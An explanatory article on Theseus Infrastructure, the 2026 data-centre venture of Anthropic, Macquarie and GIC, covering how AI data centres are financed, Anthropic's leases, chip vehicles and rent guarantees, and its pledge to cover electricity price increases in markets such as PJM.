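# Theseus Infrastructure, the Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC data centre venture of August 2026

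## The three parties and how a leased data centre is paid for

Theseus Infrastructure will develop data centres and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic announced the company on 10 August 2026 with Macquarie Asset Management, a fund manager, and GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. Funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus with GIC and provide most of the equity (the owners' own money) for each project, according to the joint press release (Macquarie, 2026). Anthropic will be the main tenant and has promised to cover electricity price increases that the sites would otherwise cause for consumers. The partners will look for sites in the United States first. They did not publish a budget, capacity or timetable.

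Anthropic, founded in 2021 and led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, makes Claude, a large language model that it sells to businesses, software developers and consumers. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion when it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, up from $183 billion the previous December. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion by May 2026, roughly five times the figure of about $9 billion five months earlier. As sales grow, Anthropic needs more compute, the processing capacity used to train AI models and answer their users.

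Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie, pools outside investors' money into funds that buy assets, especially infrastructure. It managed $497.6 billion at the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (2026). Three weeks before the Theseus announcement, it completed the sale of another data centre company.

GIC is a sovereign wealth fund that Singapore set up in 1981 to manage the state's savings. It has more than 2,500 staff and holdings in over 40 countries. GIC had dealt with Anthropic before Theseus. In May 2026, for instance, it was one of the backers of a new firm that Anthropic founded with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to install Claude in other companies' operations (GIC, 2026).

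### The layers of an AI site

Engineers size data centres by electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Some figures count only the power that reaches the computers, the "IT" load. Others count the whole site, including cooling, and are usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, current to December 2026, gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Of the $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

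Land costs little compared with the rest of a data centre, but the grid connection often takes the longest to get. A developer normally owns or rents the plot, while the utility owns the high-voltage lines that reach it. Land does not wear out, and a good grid connection can serve several users in succession. TeraWulf, an American developer that began in cryptocurrency mining, paid a total of about $302 million for a closed aluminium smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. That is about $0.6 billion per gigawatt, and the site came with a working substation and lines that had supplied a 480 MW load for decades. Developers who start from an empty field can wait years. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives five years from connection request to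 operation for projects built in 2022. Where the region also needs new power plants and transmission lines, the consultancy McKinsey assumes another $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt, according to figures reproduced in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

The building stands on the land, with its cooling plant, transformers and backup generators. The industry calls it a powered shell until computers are installed. It lasts for decades and may belong to a specialist landlord, a group of investors or a technology company that uses it itself. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of the shell at $8 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI puts it at $12 billion. A TeraWulf filing with Kentucky's energy cabinet gives $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $9.5 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, based on the company's experience at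 two earlier sites. Theseus will probably own only the land and building, since the announcement mentions facilities but not chips.

Chips and the network that joins them cost about twice as much as everything around them, and they age fastest. Cleary Gottlieb reports an average life of around seven years and a minority view that it is nearer three. Estimates for a whole site differ mainly because of this equipment. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while the chipmaker Nvidia was citing $50 billion to $60 billion. The manufacturer Foxconn has since given $47 billion for sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, as Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports. The chips can belong to the tenant, a cloud company, or a separate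 financing company that leases them out. At Hawesville, TeraWulf expects Anthropic to fund about $10 billion of computing equipment, against its own $3.5 billion to $4 billion for buildings and site works. The equipment comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt using the 401 MW in the lease, or $27 billion using the 370 MW in the filing, and both are close to Epoch AI's general figure.

The site buys its electricity from a utility, a power plant or a wholesale market. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year, assuming a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that always draws full power. Epoch AI's model of yearly costs uses a price of 8.34 cents and computers running at 71% of capacity, which comes to about $0.6 billion including cooling.

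The same model converts purchase prices into yearly costs, including a return on capital, at about 24% of the price for servers and 13% for the building. That comes to roughly $6.2 billion a year for $26 billion of servers and $1.6 billion for a $12 billion building. The building therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI calculates as the total cost of a gigawatt site. The total rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A landlord who owns only the land and building avoids most of that uncertainty, though not all of it, because newer chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can provide.

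### From signed lease to first rent

The developer of a leased data centre finds a site and a tenant before constructing the building. TeraWulf bought the Hawesville site in February 2026 and signed a 15-year electricity agreement in March. In July, when most of the data centre was still only planned, it announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic. Anthropic is the anchor tenant, the main tenant whose promise to pay rent allows a developer to raise money for construction.

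The developer next puts the site, the lease and the construction contracts into a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to own particular assets and owe the debt raised against them. If the project fails, its lenders have a claim on that vehicle but usually not on the developer's other sites. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes a common arrangement in which investors share a holding company that owns the vehicle. Theseus appears to be such a holding company, with a separate vehicle for each site, but the partners have not published its structure.

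The vehicle is funded by equity and project debt. The owners provide the equity, which takes losses first and keeps whatever is left after the lenders are paid. Project debt is lent against the income of a single project, here the rent, and is usually much the larger part. Riot Platforms, which according to Barchart has leased capacity at Rockdale in Texas to Anthropic, aims to borrow 80% to 90% of its costs. At that ratio, a $12 billion building would need $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion of equity. If Theseus borrows on similar terms, the "majority of the equity" that Macquarie's funds and GIC have promised will cover a small part of each construction bill, and lenders will cover most of the rest.

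The borrowing often comes in two stages, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). A bank or private lending fund first lends the money for construction. Once the building is finished and leased, the owner sells a bond to long-term investors and repays the first loan. Some developers instead borrow from institutional investors at the outset. Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of debt that project companies raised before construction for five sites, all for Anthropic's use, with a total IT capacity of 1.43 GW. That is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the full price of a building of that capacity.

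Construction follows, and at the large sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey, the time from the start of work to the first gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The landlord hands over the building in parts, so rent begins in stages too. At Hawesville, TeraWulf plans the first delivery for the second half of 2027 and the last for early 2028. Until rent begins, the project pays interest but has no income. After that, the rent is paid out in a fixed order, with lenders ahead of owners. Moody's *Case Study* of a TeraWulf subsidiary lists the usual protections for lenders, including a controlled account that receives the rent and a reserve for debt payments.

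### Why the tenant's credit matters

Lenders to such a project depend on one company's rent for ten or twenty years. If the tenant fails, they are left with a very large building built for one customer and have to find another that can use several hundred megawatts. Clifford Chance therefore treats the tenant's credit, together with any guarantee behind the rent, as the upper limit on the debt's rating. A well-drafted lease can bring the rating up to that limit but not above it.

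The lease should give the tenant no right to leave at will. Its first term should be long enough to repay the loan, because rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that the tenant may decline. Construction Dive quotes Moody's as finding that more and more new financings can repay their construction debt within the initial lease.

Anthropic is an awkward tenant by this standard because, although its sales have grown very fast, lenders have only a few years of accounts to judge how it would fare in a bad market. The usual remedy is credit support, a stronger company's promise to pay if the tenant or borrower does not. At the five sites in Epoch AI's count, Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Hawesville, TeraWulf expects Anthropic's own rent to be backed by investment-grade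 credit support (investment grade is the upper range of credit ratings, for borrowers unlikely to default).

A loan for chips best shows how much such a promise is worth. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a vehicle that buys Google's AI processors, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into use, supports $30 billion of the debt. The largest supported portion pays 5.75% interest, and the unsupported $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI reads the gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last. The loan also shows that some investors will lend on Anthropic's credit without a guarantor, though at a higher interest rate and for a much smaller sum.

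The comparison is rougher for buildings. Clifford Chance compares two bonds that the same developer sold about six weeks apart. One was for River Bend in Louisiana, one of the five Anthropic sites, where a large technology company guarantees an unrated tenant. The other was for Beacon Point in Texas, where the tenant is itself a highly rated technology company. Investors accepted a return roughly 0.2 percentage points lower on Beacon Point. The firm warns that timing and construction terms also differed, but the small gap suggests that a good guarantee gives investors most of the security that a good tenant would.

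A rent guarantee offers little protection if the data centre never opens. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins, and TeraWulf has to complete construction. The debt there pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of delay and partly to the limits on Google's support.

### Cloud service, leased building, owned building

Leasing a building is a less familiar way for AI companies to get compute than buying reserved capacity. Their partnership deals typically buy reserved chips, network bandwidth and storage, but no real estate, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is one such deal. It costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lender could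 hardly make a twenty-year loan against a contract that can end in three months. 22V Research (2026) estimates that recent cloud deals cost about $16 million per megawatt a year and the powered shell alone about $2 million, but a tenant who pays the lower price still has to obtain the chips, electricity and staff.

| | Buying cloud service | Leasing a building | Owning a building |
|---|---|---|---|
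| What the AI company pays for | Working chips, by time or capacity | Space with power and cooling | The whole site |
| Who raises money for the building | Cloud provider | Landlord and its lenders | AI company |
| Who supplies the chips | Cloud provider | AI company, or a firm that leases chips to it | AI company |
| Length of commitment | Often a few years, sometimes with short notice | 10 to 25 years in recent deals | Decades, unless it sells |
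| Rough price per MW | $16 million a year | $2 million a year, plus chips and electricity | $38 million at the start, plus running costs |

Actual arrangements can combine several contracts. At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic pays one company for use of the building and help running the equipment, and another for the chips inside. Separate lenders finance each.

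## How Anthropic moved from cloud contracts to leased buildings, up to August 2026

Anthropic's largest compute contracts are cloud agreements with Amazon and Google, two of its main investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the cloud company bears the loss, so nobody else has to guarantee the contract.

According to filings that capefearadvisors collected, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips. The two companies enlarged their agreement in April 2026. Press reports put its value near $100 billion, though Amazon's accounts mention only an "amended commercial arrangement" and give no figure. Amazon will also lend Anthropic money as it meets targets for delivering the compute.

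Google bought about 10% of Anthropic for $300 million in 2023 and added $2 billion soon afterwards, according to Quartz (2026). In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its TPU chips, totalling more than 1 GW. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion more. The enlarged cloud agreement commits Anthropic to spending about $200 billion over five years for 5 GW of capacity, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

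Also in April, Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google, disclosed that Anthropic would get 3.5 GW of TPU compute through it. This may overlap with the 5 GW, because Anthropic says it agreed the 5 GW with Google and Broadcom together. Broadcom added that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its "continued commercial success".

### Fluidstack and the first dedicated sites

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with Fluidstack, a British AI computing start-up. The sum was more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Anthropic planned to build first in Texas and New York and later elsewhere, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026).

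Fluidstack had already begun renting buildings. In August 2025 it signed three ten-year leases with TeraWulf at Lake Mariner in New York, for more than 360 MW and about $6.7 billion in rent, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). A month later it leased a site at Colorado City, Texas, from Cipher Mining for ten years and about $3 billion, Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. Both landlords were bitcoin miners that already had large grid connections for their own machines.

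Anthropic uses these sites through Fluidstack, so it is not the landlord's tenant. In notes on a personal website, Lockwood describes Fluidstack as a buffer that spares Anthropic from owning land, signing power contracts and looking after the hardware.

Anthropic took a more visible part in December 2025, when it announced a partnership with Fluidstack and Hut 8, another bitcoin miner. The partnership covered up to 2,295 MW, but only about a ninth of that was a definite project, according to Milburn (2025) in *US AI infrastructure set for major expansion*. Hut 8 would first build 245 MW of IT capacity at River Bend in Louisiana. If the site could get the power for up to 1,000 MW more, Hut 8 would have to offer that space to its partners before anyone else, under a right of first offer. Hut 8 and Anthropic would then "explore" developing up to 1,050 MW elsewhere.

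By August 2026, developers had raised project debt for five Fluidstack sites. Epoch AI lists the capacity and debt of each site, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Project debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
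| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

### How Google guarantees the rent

Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent because Fluidstack was too young a company to support this much borrowing alone. If Fluidstack stops paying after a lease at Lake Mariner has begun, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that reduces the project's debt.

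Google initially guaranteed a little under half of the first ten years' rent at each site, covering $3.2 billion of $6.7 billion at Lake Mariner and $1.4 billion of $3 billion at Colorado City. The Lake Mariner guarantee equals the project's debt, so it is large enough to protect the lenders but leaves TeraWulf's profit at risk.

Google later guaranteed $7 billion at River Bend, according to The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent*. That is more than twice the site's debt. The larger guarantee may partly explain why lenders lent $13.3 million per megawatt at River Bend and $8.5 million at Lake Mariner, though the developers' own contributions and building costs also differ by site.

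Google receives shares, or rights to buy them, in return for its guarantees. It got 5.4% of Cipher for the Colorado City guarantee and rights to buy TeraWulf shares for Lake Mariner. Google also wants customers for its TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips, and its guarantees let developers borrow more cheaply to house TPUs. The Financial Times found, according to The Decoder, that Google-backed projects pay a median interest rate of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for young cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips.

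The guarantees stood at $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025. Their maximum had grown to $16.9 billion by the end of December and $43.8 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the quarterly report of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026). The agreements last up to 15 more years, and the maximum falls as the tenants pay their rent. Alphabet records a liability of $815 million for the guarantees, about 2% of the maximum, using a method that accounts for the chance of default.

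Alphabet does not name the tenants, so its filing does not show how much of the $43.8 billion relates to Anthropic. The Financial Times's sources count ten Google-backed projects totalling 2.4 GW, about 1 GW more than the five sites in Epoch AI's list.

Google's exposure to Anthropic goes well beyond the rent, because it owns about 14% of the company and sells it chips and cloud service. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose its investment and a very large customer, and Fluidstack might also stop paying rent. Alphabet would have the right to use the empty buildings itself or sublet them. That right would be valuable if Anthropic had lost to a competitor, but much less so if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

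### SpaceX capacity at short notice

Most of the new buildings were still under construction in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to buy capacity at two existing SpaceX data centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. The fee was $1.25 billion a month, but lower in May and June 2026 while the capacity increased, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

The full term, to May 2029, would cost nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Because of the 90-day exit clause, Anthropic is only ever committed to about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX is relying on Anthropic's own credit, but its exposure is limited because it could stop the service and sell the capacity to someone else. Anthropic's risk is that it could lose both clusters in three months.

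### The vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic

The Fluidstack buildings also needed chips. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy them, while Google and Broadcom did not want to keep the equipment on their balance sheets, according to the Financial Times's sources. On 9 June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a special-purpose vehicle, AI XPV, to buy the chips. Apollo (2026) describes a first transaction of $35 billion for more than 1 GW of equipment, to go into Fluidstack sites from the middle of 2026. This equipment amounts to roughly a million TPUs.

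The arrangement works as follows:

1. Apollo's funds, Blackstone and a group of banks commit $34.5 billion in loans to the vehicle. Its owners reportedly add about $800 million of equity.
2. The vehicle draws the loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year and buys the racks of chips as they become ready.
3. Anthropic leases the racks from the vehicle for five years.
4. The vehicle uses Anthropic's payments to pay interest and repay the lenders.
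5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The lenders receive the proceeds, and Broadcom covers what is still owing on the part of the debt that it supports.

Broadcom supports the $30 billion of senior debt, $6 billion of which pays only one percentage point more than US government bonds. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion, the junior debt, depend on Anthropic and on the resale value of used chips, which nobody can know yet. Equity is only a little over 2% of the total, whereas Riot plans to put in 10% to 20% of the cost of its buildings. The senior lenders could accept so little equity because Broadcom and the junior lenders would bear most losses before they did.

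Press accounts disagree about who guaranteed the $35 billion loan. Bloomberg, as relayed by The Next Web, reported that it was Google, but Broadcom's own accounts indicate that it was Broadcom. In its June quarterly report, the company disclosed that it could owe up to $29 billion if "a customer" defaulted on five-year leases for racks of its chips. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, identifies that customer as Anthropic by comparing the filing with the public announcement of the deal. The Financial Times also identifies Broadcom as the key financial backer of the chip order, as do Campbell and Pau in The Information.

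The confusion probably arose because the chips are going into buildings whose rent Google guarantees. That guarantee protects the lenders who paid for the buildings, and Broadcom protects those who paid for the chips. The $29 billion maximum is below the $30 billion of supported debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last racks arrive.

The vehicle's founders want to use it again, to finance more than 20 GW of equipment by the end of 2028 for several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Later in August 2026 Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion more for Anthropic and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*. About $30 billion of that might be junior debt, which is riskier because senior lenders have first claim on the payments. Junior lenders would then supply nearly a third of the money, compared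 with 13% in the first transaction.

Anthropic later gave the name Anthropic Direct to its practice of leasing chips itself and placing them in dedicated buildings that partners run.

### Anthropic becomes the tenant

On 11 June 2026, two days after the chip announcement, The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and operate data centres itself. It had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, totalling more than 1 GW, and its executives had discussed having Google guarantee the rent. Google declined to comment, according to San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Some of the preliminary agreements may never have become leases.

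On 6 July, TeraWulf announced a signed 20-year lease with Anthropic at Hawesville. Anthropic will pay about $19 billion for about 401 MW, according to TeraWulf (2026), which averages $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Fluidstack has no part in the lease. Anthropic's own employees will work at the site alongside about 95 from TeraWulf, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*.

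TeraWulf wanted direct relationships too. On the same day, it agreed to sell its 50.1% share of the Abernathy project to a group led by Fluidstack. It said it would put the money into sites that it owned outright and where it dealt directly with the customer. It did not name the investment-grade company that it expects to support Anthropic's rent at Hawesville.

At the end of July, news organisations reported that Google had agreed to guarantee Anthropic's own four leases at another site, a campus that Nexus Data Centers is developing at Hubbard, Texas. The guarantee covers the rent and Anthropic's contracts to buy power from a 1.6 GW gas plant on the site. Morgan Stanley arranged a $14 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt.

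Quartz reports that Google gave only as much support as the lenders required and expects about 20% of the project in return. The campus will use TPUs, which Anthropic will finance separately through Broadcom. Anthropic and Nexus declined to comment. If the reports are right, Google extended its rent guarantee from Fluidstack to Anthropic within two months of the first news of the talks.

Riot Platforms announced another 20-year lease on 10 August, the day of the Theseus announcement. The tenant will take 191 MW at Rockdale, Texas, for $9.1 billion. Riot did not name the tenant, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot plans to deliver the first 96 MW in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

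The average rent at Rockdale is also $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Two optional five-year extensions would bring the total to $16.1 billion. Those figures fit rent that starts at about $340 million a year, or $1.8 million per megawatt, and rises 3% a year, although Riot has not published the schedule. Rising rent would also explain why the average at both sites exceeds the $2 million that 22V Research estimates for a powered shell.

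Riot announced the deal before it had secured credit support for the lease. Morgan Stanley lent Riot $573 million for the first development costs "while the investment-grade credit backstop is finalized" (Riot Platforms, 2026). Although the tenant was valued at almost a trillion dollars and had committed to twenty years of rent, Riot still needed a third party's credit support to finance the building.

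By then Anthropic's main arrangements looked like this:

| Supplier | What Anthropic rents | For how long | Whose credit supports the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud service | Several years | Anthropic's own |
| Google Cloud | Cloud service | Five years | Anthropic's own |
| SpaceX | Cloud service | Until May 2029, with a 90-day exit | Anthropic's own |
| Fluidstack | Use of buildings and help running them | Fluidstack's first leases last ten years | Google, for part of Fluidstack's rent |
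| AI XPV | Chips | Five years | Broadcom, up to $29 billion |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville | Building | 20 years | An unnamed investment-grade company |
| Nexus, Hubbard | Buildings, under four leases | Undisclosed | Google |
| Riot, Rockdale | Building | 20 years | An investment-grade company, not yet final |

### A different landlord for each site

Anthropic and Fluidstack had obtained these buildings from whichever developers already had land and power. Epoch AI points out that using several developers at once let construction go ahead in parallel. But it also required separate negotiations over each lease, loan and guarantee, and the supply of suitable sites depended on what a few former bitcoin miners owned. Hawesville was one of the largest sites, but the 3.5 GW of TPUs that Broadcom disclosed in April would fill almost nine sites of its size.

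Some of the landlords hoped to build more for Anthropic. Hut 8 had agreed to explore another 1,050 MW with the company, and TeraWulf described its lease as a framework for expansion. But both were listed companies with other customers and shareholders to satisfy, and neither had promised to keep building for Anthropic. For chips, Anthropic already had a vehicle that could raise money repeatedly from the same investors. It had no equivalent for buildings, such as a landlord with long-term funding that would keep finding new sites and building to Anthropic's needs.

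## Anthropic's 2026 promise to cover electricity price increases

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause for American consumers. Developers were still building most of its first dedicated sites at the time. Electricity prices had risen 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, and AI companies faced a growing backlash over their part in the increase. In the Theseus announcement, Anthropic applied the promise to the new sites.

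### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* contains four commitments:

1. Anthropic will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly electricity charges. This includes the share that other customers would otherwise pay.
2. It will "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its sites' needs. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and will cover the increase.
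3. It is investing in systems that cut its sites' power use when demand on the grid peaks, and in tools that make better use of the grid.
4. It will deal with local environmental effects, for instance by using water-efficient cooling. It expects its current projects to create hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs.

Anthropic firmly promises to cover grid upgrades, but it promises only to try to add new generation. Until new plants open, possibly for several years, consumers depend on its payments to cover price increases. Developers can build a data centre in one or two years, while a new power plant takes five years on average to get a grid connection, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). Google's charity helped to fund this Columbia University review.

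Anthropic makes the commitments "directly" only where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centres, it is still "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The direct commitments cover Theseus and, it seems, the Fluidstack, Hawesville, Hubbard and Rockdale sites, although Anthropic has not published a list. SpaceX's Colossus clusters were running before Anthropic became a customer, so only the weaker assurance applies to them. The same is probably true of the cloud service that Anthropic buys from Amazon and Google, which leaves a large part of its compute without a firm promise.

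Some news reports confused the promise with an ordinary power bill. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, wrote that Anthropic would pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use, which any customer has to do anyway. A data centre creates three separate costs:

| Cost | Who normally pays | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity that the site uses | The site | Nothing new |
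| Lines, substations and other grid equipment built for the site | The site pays for its direct connection, and all customers often share the cost of upgrades further away | To pay the full cost |
| Higher prices for everyone else's electricity | Everyone else | To estimate and cover the increase until new generation opens |

The most unusual part of Anthropic's promise, and the hardest to carry out, is covering the price increases its sites cause for other electricity customers. Utilities can bill a site for its power and grid equipment, but they have no standard way to bill it for those increases.

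### How a large new load raises bills

A large new electricity user can raise other people's bills by increasing the cost of the grid, the price of keeping power plants available and the price of electricity itself.

Most American households buy power through a utility whose rates a state commission sets. The commission lets the utility collect its operating costs plus a return on the value of its power plants, lines and substations, so a utility that builds more collects more. The commission then decides how much of the total households, businesses and industry each pay.

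Suppose a utility spends $500 million on grid equipment for a data centre and recovers 10% of that, or $50 million, each year. If a million households alone bear this charge, each pays $50 a year. If the data centre pays all of it, as Anthropic promises, the households pay nothing extra.

The hard part of calculating what Anthropic should pay is agreeing which equipment the data centre made necessary. Utilities often treat new transmission lines and power plants as improvements to the whole system, even when a data centre prompted them, and charge all customers for them. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found $4.3 billion of such charges in 2024, for transmission projects that connected data centres in seven states. The Kleinman Center gives a similar total, $4.4 billion, but for 2022 to 2024. Anthropic's "100%" could cover all such equipment or only the wires nearest the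 site, depending on how the utility classifies the work.

The payments also have to continue long enough to cover the cost of the equipment. Utilities are building equipment that can last 40 or 50 years, twice as long as Anthropic's longest leases. If the data centre in the illustration closed after five years, the utility would still have to recover most of the $500 million, and the commission could let it charge that amount to the remaining customers.

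In some regions, customers also pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from the Atlantic coast to the Midwest, buys this capacity in auctions. It forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin and accepts offers from plants until it has enough. Every successful plant receives the same daily price per megawatt, so extra demand can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

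For example, if the price rises by $50 per megawatt per day across 100,000 MW of capacity, the increase costs $50 × 100,000 × 365, or about $1.8 billion, a year. A 1,000 MW data centre that accounts for 1% of this capacity pays about $18 million of the increase in its own bill. Other customers pay the remaining 99%, even if their electricity use has not changed.

Actual increases have been much larger. PJM's price rose from $29 per MW-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Without a temporary cap that Pennsylvania's governor negotiated, it would have reached nearly $530. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) reports that PJM bought 138,318 MW for $16.4 billion in July 2026. That works out to about $325 per MW-day.

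High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would bring prices down. But obstacles outside the market prevent developers from building fast enough, according to New Jersey's utility regulator. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for the regulator, reports that PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030.

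Anthropic's commitment to cut its electricity use matters because a data centre that reliably switches off at peak times need not add to the capacity the grid requires. But switching off is expensive, because most of a site's costs continue while its machines are idle. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, or nearly $1 million an hour. Anthropic has not said how often it would cut its use, or by how much.

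New demand also affects the price of the electricity itself. In competitive wholesale markets, the grid operator uses the cheapest plants first and pays all of them the price bid by the last plant it needs. A large new user can require a more expensive plant to run, which raises the price for everyone. The effect is strongest where power lines are too full to bring in cheaper electricity from elsewhere. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data in which wholesale prices near data centres are up to 20% higher than in places more than 150 miles away.

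*Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, by Willison, quotes a much larger figure from Bloomberg, 267%, which compares prices near data centres with those of five years earlier. The figure therefore includes every other cause of higher prices over those years, such as fuel costs. Texas, where Anthropic has several sites, does not hold capacity auctions, so the company's data centres there would affect bills mainly through wholesale prices and grid charges.

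### How to measure one site's share

The most detailed estimates of data centres' effect on prices come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It recalculates each capacity auction under alternative scenarios, such as one without data centre demand, and compares the cost with what PJM actually paid. It attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, according to RTO Insider. For the first three auctions, it attributed $23.1 billion of $47.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). The 2026–27 figures below are those three-auction totals minus the figures for the other two years.

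| Year beginning in June | Cost of the auction | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The price cap held down the cost of the auction for 2027, which limited the amount that Monitoring Analytics could attribute to data centres or anyone else. The falling share therefore does not mean that data centres are putting less pressure on the grid.

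Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres added $10.48 to the price of each megawatt-hour in PJM in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The estimate covers only capacity, so any effect on transmission costs or on the price of electricity itself would be extra.

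About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027 came from data centres that developers had not yet built but might open in time, according to Utility Dive. Forecasts of future data centres raised the price by 61%, compared with 4% for existing and committed ones, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026).

A planned site can raise bills before it uses any electricity, because PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead. Anthropic has not said whether its payments for price effects would start when a site opens or when a utility first includes the site in a forecast. Based on the monitor's figures, most of what Anthropic owes could depend on that choice.

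One site's effect on prices is harder to calculate than the effect of all of them together. Utility Dive reports that PJM fell about 6,520 MW short of its target in the auction for 2027, and the price hit the cap. If Monitoring Analytics had removed a single 1,000 MW site from its calculation, PJM would still have been short and the price would probably have stayed at the cap. By that method, Anthropic would owe almost nothing for the site. Another method would divide the $6.5 billion in proportion to each site's demand, so Anthropic would owe $325 million for the year for a site with 5% of data centre demand. Anthropic has not said which method it would use.

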